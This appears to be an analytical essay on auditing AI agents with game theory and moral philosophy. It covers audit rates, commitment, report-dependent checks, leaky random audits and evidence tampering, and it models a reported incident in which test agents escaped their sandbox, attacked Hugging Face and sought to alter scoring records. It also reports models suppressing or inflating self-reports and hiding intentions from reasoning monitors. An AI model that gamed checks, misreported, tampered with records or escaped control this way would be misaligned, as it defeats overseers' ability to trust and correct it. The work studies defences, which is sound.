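| Reward for a catch rises from 5 to 13 | 25% | 75% | 18.75% |
| Loss from a false positive falls from 3 to 0 | 25% | 80% | 15% |

To raise compliance in this equilibrium, the company has to change the auditor's payoffs. A larger penalty is still useful if the company wants to spend less on auditing, and Tsebelis thinks the head of an organisation might use it for that purpose.

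Agarwal and colleagues also consider audits with unreliable verdicts. Suppose an audit always exposes a violation but wrongly condemns 10% of compliant work, and the auditor gets its reward for every negative verdict, right or wrong. If this reward exceeds 37, the auditor gains by auditing everything even when the agent always complies, because the rewards for mistaken verdicts alone cover its losses. The game then has an equilibrium in which the agent always complies, the auditor audits every task, and the agent loses an average of 1.2 per task for violations it didn't commit.

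### How far the paradox holds

Even within the model, the claim that penalties don't affect compliance holds only for penalties that are already large enough to deter an agent who expects to be caught. If the reward gap is only 2, the agent gains from a violation even when an audit is certain, so it always violates and the auditor always audits. Increasing the gap from 2 to 12 therefore raises compliance from 0 to 50%, but further increases have no effect.

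Tsebelis extends the argument to games with many kinds of crime and many ways of policing them. He claims that any two-player game with no equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one equilibrium in randomised ones. This is true of the two-by-two game but not in general. Suppose two players each choose a room and a side of a coin. If they pick the same room, they play matching pennies, in which one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. If they pick different rooms, both lose heavily. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices but has a randomised one in each room. In larger games, a change in penalties could therefore move the players from one equilibrium to another.

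He also argues that drivers and police would reach the equilibrium rates even if they weren't very rational and simply switched to whatever had recently worked better for them. Later results on learning make this doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues cite proofs that a broad class of learning rules can cycle in games and cannot settle stably on a randomised equilibrium like this one. The rates may still average out near the equilibrium over a long period, but there would be stretches in which hardly anyone complied.

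The evidence on people supports only half of the prediction. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime, and counts it as indirect support for his model. But the evidence could also be weak because the data were poor, even if penalties did deter crime. Tsebelis notes that a rise in crime may lead to harsher penalties, which would hide a deterrent effect. Laboratory experiments are more informative because the experimenter sets the penalty. Agarwal and colleagues summarise these experiments as showing that higher punishment reduces inspection, as the model predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the model predicts in equilibrium.

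Other critics have asked whether the result holds when the game is repeated or has more than two players. The order of moves matters too. Tsebelis says his equilibrium also holds when the two sides move one after the other, and gives the example of a country that breaks a rule before another decides whether to impose sanctions. But if the auditor in our example could see a violation before deciding whether to act, it would act on every violation, since a catch earns it 4. The agent would foresee this and always comply.

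### Committing to an audit rate

The auditor can also move first by committing to an audit rate. Suppose the company audits a random 26% of migrations and cannot change this rate later. A violation is then worth 3 − 0.26 × 12 = −0.12, so the agent always complies. The company audits only one percentage point more than in the equilibrium without commitment, but compliance rises from 50% to 100%.

The auditor has to commit because each of these audits finds nothing and lowers its payoff by 4. If it could revise its decision, it would stop auditing, and the agent would start taking the shortcut again. Tsebelis's argument about police applies only when they have not committed to a patrol rate. He considers police who patrol more often than the equilibrium rate and rejects this as an equilibrium, because they will want to patrol less once drivers obey. He calls this a Stackelberg equilibrium,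 the usual term for a game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, but a leader who has committed to a rate cannot reduce it afterwards.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives the best audit rates for a principal that can commit to them. In one example, half of the applicants for a payment are entitled to 1 and half to 2, but anyone can claim 2. An audit costs the principal 1, and an applicant caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. The principal values an honest report at 3 from the first group and 4 from the second, and a false report at 0.

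An applicant entitled to 1 gets 1 by being honest and an average of $2 - 4p$ by lying, where $p$ is the audit rate for claims of 2. Lying therefore gets the applicant more on average if $p$ is below 25%. After payments, audit costs and penalties, the principal's average payoff per applicant is $p$ if these applicants lie and $2 - p/2$ if they are honest. It rises from almost 0.25 just below the threshold to almost 1.875 just above it.

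At exactly 25%, the applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the principal. So no audit rate is exactly optimal, because any rate above 25% could be a little lower and still exceed the threshold. The principal can choose a rate slightly above 25%, and Das and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for getting arbitrarily close to the best payoff.

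They also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never reduces the best payoff a committed principal can approach. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve its audit rates and spend less on audits without changing the applicants' incentives or the expected penalties. In the example, a penalty of 8 lowers the threshold to 12.5% and raises the limit on the principal's payoff from 1.875 to 1.9375. The audit rate halves, as in Tsebelis's model, but here everyone remains honest.

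However, ensuring honesty isn't always worth the expense to the principal. If fewer than 1 in 17 applicants were entitled only to the lower payment, the principal in this example would do better to audit nobody and let every applicant claim 2. The model also assumes that audits are always accurate, and Das and colleagues leave noisy verification to future work.

Their model follows a line of research that goes back to the economist Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification, in which one party knows something that the other can verify only at a cost. Agarwal and colleagues describe later models that show when it is best to audit at random and to make the chance of an audit depend on what the other party reports. Das and colleagues' principal, for example, has no reason to audit claims of 1, because nobody gains by falsely claiming 1. The company could similarly ask the migration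 agent which method it used and audit only reports of careful work, since an agent that admits to the shortcut has already told the company what an audit would find.

It also matters who makes the commitment. If the auditor, rather than the company, commits to a rate and wants only to maximise its own reward, it would choose a rate that produces no compliance. If it audits just under 25% of tasks, the agent always violates, and the auditor earns almost 0.25 × 4 = 1 per task. If it audits more, the agent complies and the auditor loses money. Luciano Andreozzi reached a similarly awkward result in his 2004 paper *Rewarding policemen increases crime*. To get full compliance, someone who cares about the violations themselves has to make the commitment.

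A company that cannot trust itself to keep auditing may be able to hand the job to a supervisor with separate rewards. Agarwal and colleagues note that this can restore commitment but also lets the supervisor and the agent collude. The supervisor may also stop looking. The economist David Rahman proposes occasionally inducing a violation to see whether the supervisor reports it. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar check for AI, in which a judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a hidden random sample of the rest. In our example, with a loss of 12 and an accurate judge, sampling just over 25% of answers would deter violations even if the auditor never flagged anything.

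### Training a solver and an auditor together

In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards instead of committing to an audit rate. Their ideal is a solver that always behaves well and an auditor that rarely has to look. This cannot be an exact equilibrium, because a solver that faces no audits gains by misbehaving. In theory, a designer could get close with the formulas above. A reward of 397 for a catch and a gap of 300 give 99% compliance with 1% auditing. But learning models may not settle at the equilibrium, and may not be able to produce those rates under any setting of their weights. Since training changes a model's behaviour only gradually, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a controller could keep the pair near the ideal by adjusting the rewards as the models drift.

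They tested adaptive rewards on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that should fail if there is a bug, or abstains. Separate tests determine whether the program is correct.

Training had 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the solver followed by 75 to the auditor. After each round, the controller measured how well the pair did on held-out problems, scoring each outcome by its value to the principal:

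- a correct program that the auditor leaves alone: 1
- a wrong program that it catches: 0.5
- an abstention by the solver: 0.1
- a correct program that it wrongly flags: −0.3
- a wrong program that it misses: −1

The controller then chose one of eight reward profiles for the next round. For example, one profile rewarded the auditor more for catches, and another rewarded the solver more for abstaining. The controller used Thompson sampling, a method that favours options with good results so far but keeps trying those whose results are still uncertain.

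Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines. Two trained both models with fixed rewards, and the third trained only the solver, with the same total number of updates. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all the solver's responses, including abstentions, that were wrong programs. Before training, this rate was 61.9% on held-out problems.

| Training | Rewards | Hallucination rate after training |
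|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | One of eight profiles in each round | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | The profile on which the other seven are based | 59.8% |
| Fixed binary | 1 or 0 for each outcome | 60.8% |
| Solver only | 1 for a correct program, otherwise 0 | 62.2% |

The adaptive rate is 52% lower than the best baseline's. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the adaptive rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the fixed binary rewards.

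Much of the improvement comes from abstaining, which lowers this measure whether or not the solver gets better at programming. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained 97.5% of the time and its hallucination rate fell to 1%. The adaptive solver abstained more selectively. When they forced it to answer the held-out problems it would have skipped, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all the problems. The difference was smaller on LiveCodeBench, where it failed 99% of the problems it would have skipped and 85% of all the problems.

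The adaptive system also solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the fixed binary one, and it scored lower on the principal's values than the original model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low score to the system's many abstentions on a harder set of problems. The principal's values also contribute, because they score a wrong answer above an abstention when the auditor has more than about a 73% chance of catching the error.

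With the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time partway through training, and the principal's value stayed negative throughout. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a direct example of the problem in the theory, that a better solver gives the auditor less reason to check. But almost 60% of this solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end, so a competent auditor would have had plenty to catch. Another possible explanation is that the auditor struggled to write good tests. The default rewards deducted 2 for an invalid test and gave only 1 for a catch, which makes abstaining attractive to an auditor that often writes invalid tests.

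It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. By the end of training, its estimates of the eight profiles' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each profile between 8 and 11 times. Random switching might have worked just as well, but no baseline switched profiles at random. Each method also had only one full training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

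The experiment also doesn't closely match the argument for changing the rewards. To hold two models away from an equilibrium, the controller has to act before they finish adapting. In this experiment, it was designed to wait for them to adapt. Agarwal and colleagues also varied the schedule, and found that 40 long rounds gave better results than 80 or 160 shorter ones. This fits their other description of the method, as a search for rewards under which the two models settle into better behaviour.

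## Checks the agent can influence

An auditor that can't check everything may use the agent's report to choose what to check. In Das and colleagues' model, the principal audits only claims for the larger payment. Honest applicants lose nothing, because the audits are always accurate. When audits are noisy and an honest report would trigger one, the agent has a reason to under-report. An agent may also find out in advance which tasks the auditor will check, or alter the evidence afterwards.

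### Audits that follow the report

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a check on a language model's explanations. The model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a rating, a verifier changes that part of the input a few times and counts how often the answer changes. The true influence, $\Delta$, is the probability that the answer changes. Each test requires running the model again, so the verifier can check only some of the ratings.

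Suppose the verifier checks a rating $p$ with $n$ tests, and the answer changes in a share $D$ of them. The model then loses $(p - D)^2$. Its expected loss is

$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first term is the error in the rating. The second is the noise from using only a few tests, which the rating does not affect. A scoring rule is proper if telling the truth gives the best expected score. This rule is proper as long as the verifier decides what to check without looking at the ratings, because the model can then reduce only the first term.

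Suppose the company asks the migration agent to rate how much the deadline and the size of the database each influenced its choice of method, and the true influence of each factor is 0.5. The company checks one of the two ratings, using three tests. An honest agent loses only the 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 that comes from noise in the tests. An agent that says neither factor mattered loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. If the company picks which rating to check at random, the agent does better by being honest.

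If the company concentrates on the factors that the agent calls important, so that the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, the agent can avoid the scoring rule altogether, even though the rule itself hasn't changed. An agent that rates both factors at 0 gives the company nothing to check and loses nothing, while an honest agent still loses 0.083.

This result depends partly on the model's convention that a report of all zeros leads to no checks. It would help if the company always checked something, but the agent could still gain by hiding a factor. Suppose the deadline has an influence of 0.5 and the size of the database 0.9, so the noise is 0.083 for the deadline and 0.03 for the size. An honest agent loses 0.049 on average. An agent that rates the deadline at 0 and the size honestly loses only 0.03, because the company always checks the size.

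### Why a bonus causes inflation

If agents report too little, the company could pay them for reporting. Zhang and colleagues show that this creates the opposite problem.

Suppose that only the deadline matters, with an influence of 0.5, and that the company adds a bonus of 0.25 whenever it checks a rating above 0. An honest agent receives 0.25 − 0.083 = 0.167. If the agent also gives the size of the database a rating of 0.15, the company checks that rating 23% of the time. Each of these checks gives the agent 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.228, so its average payoff rises to 0.181. The false claim helps the agent because tests of an irrelevant factor have no noise, and a small exaggeration reduces the payoff less than the noise in testing a real influence does.

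### A random floor

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a share $\alpha$ of the checks for factors chosen at random, regardless of what the agent reports, and allocating the rest according to the ratings. The total number of checks stays the same.

In the first example, an agent that rates everything at 0 faces only the random checks and loses $0.333\alpha$ on average. An honest agent loses 0.083 whatever $\alpha$ is, so honesty is better than rating everything at 0 if $\alpha$ is above 25%.

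The floor can be smaller if the tests are less noisy. With ten tests per check, 9% would be enough. The floor has to be larger if the influences are weak, because an agent that denies a weak influence is nearly right. With three tests per check and both influences at 0.1, the floor would have to exceed 75%. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists, but their proof compares honesty only with hiding everything. They tested numerically the reports that hide or distort some of the factors.

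They also calculated the best reports for an artificial agent that maximises its expected score exactly, using influences measured on four sets of questions. On a sample of 600 cases, the agent suppressed 39.7% of factors when checks followed its ratings. It rated all factors truthfully when checks ignored its ratings, and 98.4% of them with a floor of 10%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gave the same figures. A third rule, the spherical score, reduced suppression to 26.1%.

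A floor of 10% was probably enough in most of these cases because many influences were close to 0 or 1, where repeated tests usually agree. These extreme values also make the suppression figure harder to interpret. If every influence is exactly 0 or 1, as in the paper's main example about a hiring decision, the tests have no noise, and the agent does equally well by hiding a factor or reporting it honestly. Some of the suppression may therefore depend on how the program broke ties.

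Without the bonus, the agent suppressed 36.9% of factors across the full set of 4,000 cases and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. With the bonus, it inflated 63.1% of all factors. The matching figures suggest that the inflated factors were the ones with no influence, and that without the bonus the agent hid every factor that did have influence.

### What language models do with the incentive

Zhang and colleagues then gave a menu of possible reports to five commercial language models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. The menu included the truthful report, one that rated everything at 0, one that inflated everything, and several in between. The prompt described how the verifier would choose what to check and included an instruction to maximise the model's expected reward.

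In one version, the prompt also stated the expected reward for each report. The models almost always chose to suppress everything when checks depended on the ratings, and almost always chose the truthful report when checks were random. In the other version, the prompt only described the mechanism, and the models had to work out the best report themselves. They chose the truthful report much less often under random checks, and changed their choices much less when the rule changed.

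The first version mainly shows that these models will misreport when told to maximise a reward and shown that misreporting increases it. It is weak evidence that they would find the incentive on their own. In a further experiment, the models played repeated rounds and saw their past scores. They suppressed more when checks depended on their ratings, and the pattern was clearer for the two strongest models in a longer game of 20 rounds. Feedback or training could therefore teach a model an incentive that it doesn't work out from a description.

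A model can also fail to report an influence without any strategic motive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether Helen or John was good at maths. Its answer changed when the researchers changed the candidates' genders, but it rated gender's influence at 0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed an answer to one of ten paragraphs, although removing any of them would have changed the answer. Checks based on the models' ratings would miss these omissions, but a minimum rate of random checks would sometimes catch them, whatever their cause.

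### Random audits the agent can foresee

Randomizing a check protects it only if the agent can't tell whether a particular task will be checked. Gans and Holden (2026) pose the general question in their paper's title, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* According to *Blindfold* (2026), certifying an agent through random audits requires hiding the draw from it until it has committed to an action. The agent may know the audit rate, and deterrence works only if it expects a high enough rate.

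At the audit rate of 26% from the previous section, for example, a shortcut is worth 0.12 less than careful migration, so an agent that knows only the rate migrates carefully. But if the agent can see which tasks the company will audit, it migrates carefully on those and takes the shortcut on the other 74%, so the company finds no shortcuts in its audits.

A partial leak can also undermine deterrence. Suppose the server responds slowly in half of the audited tasks and never otherwise. When the server is fast, the chance of an audit falls to 0.13 / 0.87, or about 15%. This is too low to deter the agent, so it takes the shortcut in all the fast tasks, which are 87% of the total. To restore deterrence without fixing the leak, the company would have to raise the audit rate to at least 40%.

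*Blindfold* found leaks of this kind in the software it tested. An agent that knew what to look for could read them without giving anything up and make the audit results misleading. The paper proposes either enforcement software that gives no sign of the draw or a separate draw for each call the agent makes. With separate draws, a leak about one call gives the agent no information about the next.

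*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* applies a similar idea to testing. A principal gives the agent simulated tasks as well as real ones and hides which tasks are real. An agent that wants to misbehave only in real work must either behave well in both or risk exposing itself in a test. With enough tests, the principal can make either the deterrent effect or the exposing effect as strong as it likes. The exposing effect remains even if the principal cannot commit to a testing scheme or the agent gets partial hints about which tasks are real.

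### Evidence the agent can alter

Keeping the draw secret doesn't help if the agent can hide what it did before the auditor looks. An agent with an administrator's password, for example, might be able to edit the migration logs.

Suppose that erasing the traces of a shortcut always works and lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Taking the shortcut and erasing the traces then yields 3 − 1 = 2 more than careful migration, whatever the audit rate $p$. Taking the shortcut and leaving the traces yields $3 - 12p$ more than careful migration. If the company audits fewer than one in twelve tasks, the agent takes the shortcut and leaves the traces. If it audits more, the agent still takes the shortcut but erases the traces, so raising the audit rate can lead to tampering but never to careful work.

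If the company moves the logs to a server that the agent cannot change, the agent can no longer erase them. At an audit rate of 26%, the value of the best plan involving the shortcut then falls from 2 to −0.12, so the agent migrates carefully. Removing the option to erase the logs allows the audit to deter the shortcut again.

Some evidence is difficult to separate from the agent in this way. A language model's written reasoning, for example, can help a monitor detect cheating, but the model itself produces it. *Truthgate* (2026) summarises research in which monitoring coding agents' reasoning caught 95% of cases of two kinds of cheating, while monitoring only their actions and outputs caught 60%. But when training penalised the model too strongly for what the monitor saw, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

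### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability reached the internet from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, models why so many of them joined in. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, and records show when 684 of them joined the attack.

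By the time of the attack, agents on the board could produce a correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it, but the scorer might still reject it. According to the benchmark's published description, a judge also examines whether the agent reached the answer in the intended way. The agents expected this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

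METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed the agents' transcripts. Graber quotes their breakdown of the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or examples from a private dataset. Only 25 were acting on a direct assignment from another agent. An agent could have several motives, but the figure of 97 is consistent with most of them being worried about the check.

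### When tampering pays

A mean field game models a large population in which each agent responds to the population as a whole rather than to particular members. Graber's central result follows from the choice of a single agent.

Suppose an agent already has an improper answer, and a passing score counts as 1. The agent believes with probability $\pi$ that the scorer checks how it got the answer, so its expected score is $1 - \pi$ if it does nothing. If it attacks, it tries to alter the record of what it did, and it passes for certain if it succeeds. It succeeds at rate $\psi$, the reachability of the record. It also expects to be caught at rate $\eta$, the perceived hazard, and being caught would end its run with a score of 0.

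Altering the record raises the agent's expected score by $\pi$, from $1 - \pi$ to 1. Getting caught costs it the $1 - \pi$ that it would otherwise have expected. An attack is therefore worth making if

$$\pi\psi > (1 - \pi)\eta$$

or, after collecting the terms in $\pi$,

$$\pi > \frac{\eta}{\psi + \eta}$$

The table gives the belief that the agent needs before an attack pays.

| Perceived hazard | Reachability of the record | The agent attacks if its belief is above |
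|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, so it never attacks |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

For example, an agent with a belief of 0.6 attacks when both rates are 1, because 0.6 exceeds 0.4. If reachability falls to 0.5, the left side falls to 0.3 and the agent leaves the record alone.

Graber also lets agents care about helping the others on the board, since a method that one agent finds may work for everyone. This adds to the reachability a term that grows with the number of agents present. If the term is 0.5 and both rates are 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

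Believing that a check will happen encourages an agent to tamper with the record, because the agent gains more by altering it and has less to lose. An agent that is sure nobody will check already expects a full score, so an attack would only put that score at risk. But if the agent expects a check and is almost sure to fail it, it has almost no expected score to lose.

The same belief can deter an agent from getting an improper answer in the first place. Graber assumes that an agent with a solvable task is certain to pass if it works honestly. With a belief of 0.8, taking an answer from the board would lower its expected score from 1 to 0.2. But an agent with an impossible task scores 0 if it works honestly, so taking an answer raises its expected score to 0.2. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from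 this group. Many of the agents that the check did not deter therefore got improper answers, and believing in the check then made tampering attractive to them.

### Removing the motive

The inequality suggests three ways to prevent an attack. First, the company could convince agents that nobody checks how they get their answers. This removes the motive to tamper, but an evaluation that lets agents cheat undetected can't measure what it was meant to.

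It could instead put the record out of reach, for example in a log that nobody can edit. If the reachability is 0 and the agent perceives any hazard, an attack has a downside and no benefit, whatever the agent believes short of certainty. If the agent perceives no hazard, it is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Graber acknowledges that this result is close to true by definition, because an attack in the model is useful only for altering the record. An agent might want information about the scorer for another reason, such as deciding whether to keep working on its task, and a log that it cannot edit would not remove that motive.

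The third way is to make agents expect to be caught, for example by planting decoy credentials that trigger an alarm. To deter tampering, the hazard must be at least $\pi\psi/(1-\pi)$. With a reachability of 1, this is 9 for an agent that believes it will fail the check with probability 0.9, and 99 for one that puts the probability at 0.99. The agents most convinced that they will fail are therefore the hardest to deter. The hazard also has to stay credible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only a week after activity on the board had died down, and agents that saw others attack without consequences had reason to lower their estimate of the risk. The model doesn't include this kind of learning.

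Making OpenAI's scorer as strict as the published one would not have prevented the attack. The agents already believed the scorer was that strict, so they would have had the same motive, and with the stricter scorer, altering the record might have improved their scores.

An experimental study by Huang and colleagues, which Graber cites, supports the part of this advice about protecting the evidence, but it doesn't test Graber's explanation of why agents attack it. They recommend keeping AI research agents' metrics outside the agents' control and recomputing the results independently. They also found that agents evaded the next review more often after getting feedback on an attempt that the reviewers had caught.

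### How well the model fits the incident

Graber compared several versions of the model with published METR and Redwood data on when agents joined the board and the attack. For about 32 hours, roughly 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. The share then rose to 92% over about 13 hours. When every agent in the model held the same belief and learned of each discovery at once, too many joined in the same hour to match the data.

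A better version gives the agents different beliefs and treats each public discovery about how to attack as an increase in reachability. If the hazard is 1 and reachability rises from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5 and then to 0.33. Agents with the strongest belief attack from the start, others join after each discovery, and those with the weakest belief never attack.

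This version reproduces five of the six features Graber set out to match, including the total share of agents that attacked and the timing of the rise. In the best fit, the agents do not affect one another, so differences in belief and a series of discoveries are enough to produce these features. But Graber searched about 3,000 combinations of settings to find that fit and took the times of the discoveries from the record. Nobody has measured the agents' beliefs. The model implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain that the scorer would check, and reading the transcripts could test this.

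It underestimates how many agents were attacking late in the episode, predicting about 83% of those on the board when the actual figure was 92%. It also treats joining the attack as irreversible, although 28 of the 684 attackers stopped while their runs continued.

The larger gap is that the model doesn't explain where the discoveries came from. When Graber made them depend on the attackers' combined effort, the model could not reproduce their timing, partly because agents did better by waiting for others to make them. The METR and Redwood review, as Graber describes it, attributes the discoveries to a few agents, some of which directed the work of others. One agent sent an estimated tenth of all assignments on the board. The model therefore describes the hundreds of agents that responded to the discoveries but leaves out the few that made them. A discovery posted by one agent made the record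 seem easier to reach for all of them, so to remove the motive, a company has to keep the record out of reach of even the most capable agent.

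## Rules the agent accepts as reasons

Penalties and audits deter an agent only while it expects them to leave it worse off. An agent can also obey a rule because it accepts the rule. Once it sees that the rule forbids the shortcut, it stops counting what it would gain by taking it. Both kinds of agent migrate carefully as long as the company audits often enough, but they may act differently from each other when the audits stop.

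### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits the friend may have a case, but thinks he must obey orders and that it isn't for him to judge this one.

According to Raz, the order gives Jeremy both an ordinary reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Jeremy can think about his friend's arguments and even agree with them, but he doesn't act on them.

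An exclusionary reason differs from a very heavy ordinary reason in how the agent responds when the stakes change. If the rule against the shortcut simply counts for 5 in the migration agent's calculation, the shortcut is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the agent migrates carefully. If the shortcut's value rises to 20, it is worth 15 after the deduction and the agent takes it. If the rule instead excludes any gain in speed or convenience from the calculation, the agent still migrates carefully when the value rises to 20.

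An exclusionary reason can also have a limited scope, so that the agent responds to the kind of reason rather than to its size. Suppose the rule excludes speed and convenience as reasons to use the shortcut, but not the safety of the records. If the old database is about to fail, the agent may use the shortcut to save a few records, although it would not have used it to save a week of work.

Raz uses another case to argue that ignoring good reasons can be rational. Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement, not because she thinks it is a bad investment. Similarly, suppose the migration agent values every shortcut at 10, but half of them are really worth 2. Shortcuts are then worth 6 on average, so the agent gains 1 per task by following a rule against them. An agent that corrected its estimate to 6 would not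 need the rule. The rule helps an agent that knows about the error in advance but can't rely on itself to correct for it at the time.

### Side constraints

A rule can forbid an agent from doing something, or it can give the agent the goal of keeping the total number of violations low. Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning their homes, and punishing an innocent person would calm it. Someone who wants to minimise violations of rights would punish the innocent person. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights.

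Tarsney gives a simple test for constraints in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. A theory has a constraint against a kind of act if it tells you not to perform one such act even to prevent several others. Suppose five other agents are about to take the forbidden shortcut of using the administrator's password, and the migration agent can stop them by using the password once to change it. An agent that minimises violations would do so, since one violation is better than five, but an agent with a side constraint against using the password would not.

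Developers can write this into an agent's instructions. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a deontological agent, one that follows duties rather than pursuing the best results. One article forbids the agent to violate a constraint even to prevent similar or worse violations by others. That article doesn't settle whether the agent may break a rule once to stop itself from breaking it more often later. A limit on the agent's average number of violations would allow the single violation, because only the total matters under such a limit.

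### What choices can reveal

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, asks how an agent that restricts itself differs from one that simply has unusual preferences. The self-restricting agent narrows a menu $S$ to a permitted part $K(S)$ and picks the best option there. Sen shows that we can always describe the same choices as pursuing a preference over the whole menu, if that preference may change with the menu.

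For each menu $S$, we can define a new ranking that keeps the agent's original order among the permitted options, $K(S)$, and puts every forbidden option below them. If the rule permits at least one option, the best option in $S$ under the new ranking is the best option in $K(S)$ under the original one.

If the rule always forbids the same options, a single new ranking fits the agent's choices from every menu. The migration agent, for example, chooses exactly as an agent that ranks the shortcut last would. If what the rule permits depends on the menu, as with Sen's guest who won't take the only apple, the choices can violate contraction consistency, and then no single ranking fits them. But some menu-dependent preference always fits, so an observer can't prove from menu choices alone that an agent is following a rule.

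Sen thinks this formal equivalence leaves out something important about the person choosing. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, so his reluctance is about choosing it. The migration agent might likewise refuse to take the shortcut but not object if a human took it.

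To find out why an agent obeys a rule, we have to change something other than its options. In the following table, the company detects 30% of shortcuts and fines the agent 12 for each one it detects, which lowers the expected value of a shortcut by 3.6. One agent cares only about the fine. Another also dislikes breaking rules, which lowers the value of a shortcut by a further 4. The third accepts the rule as settling the matter. Careful migration is worth 7 in every case.

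| Agent | Audits in place | No audits | No audits, shortcut worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the fine | Careful (shortcut worth 6.4) | Shortcut (10) | Shortcut (20) |
| Dislikes breaking rules | Careful (2.4) | Careful (6) | Shortcut (16) |
| Accepts the rule | Careful | Careful | Careful |

Stopping the audits exposes the agent that cares only about the fine, but only if it believes nobody is checking. If it suspects a hidden audit, it may behave like the others. Making the shortcut more valuable can then help distinguish an agent that dislikes breaking rules from one that accepts the rule, though never conclusively. An agent that refuses a shortcut worth 1,000 might accept the rule, or its dislike of breaking rules might be greater than 993.

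This uncertainty is one reason to rely on incentives. Graber contrasts two ways of making agents safer: shaping what the agents are like, and shaping the game they play. Shaping the agents requires knowing or controlling what they will want, which is hard. But incentives leave the company exposed whenever its audits fail, and that is when a rule the agents accept would be most useful.

### Absolute rules and small risks

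An agent that accepts a rule still has to apply it when it isn't sure whether an action would break it. Suppose the rule is never to destroy a customer's record. The careful migration might destroy one through a bug, a human might make a mistake if asked, and the old database might fail if the agent stops.

If we represent the rule as an infinite penalty, any option with a nonzero chance of destroying a record has an expected utility of $-\infty$. Every option here carries some such chance, so an option with a one-in-a-million risk gets the same expected utility as an option with a one-in-two risk.

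Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that this difficulty affects any view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. If a rule with this priority forbids any act that risks a violation, it forbids almost everything, since anything you do today might, for example, break a promise you have forgotten. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies.

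*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a lexical order for AI systems, in which following certain instructions, such as an instruction to shut down, comes before everything else. An agent could extend this to risks by choosing the option with the lowest chance of a violation and using other payoffs only to break ties. It would then always have an option it could choose, but it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the risk from 0.0002% to 0.0001%. The paper acknowledges that lexical rules are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain, and says the agent then needs infrastructure around it that can move it to a safe state.

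*Bounded Morality* (2026) models rules as a filter on the agent's possible courses of action. A course of action has to satisfy every rule at every step, so fewer pass as the task gets longer, and in extreme cases none do.

### Two permitted risks that add up

A compromise is to forbid an act only if its risk of violating the rule exceeds some threshold, such as 5%. Suppose the agent has to move two databases, and moving each one carries an independent 4% risk of destroying a record. The rule permits each move. But the chance that at least one of them destroys a record is

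$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

so the rule forbids doing both.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this objection with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Suppose an absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person, but we may shoot because our confidence that the skier is guilty passes some threshold. If a second skier threatens another ten people, our confidence may pass the threshold for each skier's guilt but not for the guilt of both. We then seem to be permitted to shoot either skier, whatever we do about the other, but forbidden to shoot both. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then doing both is permissible.

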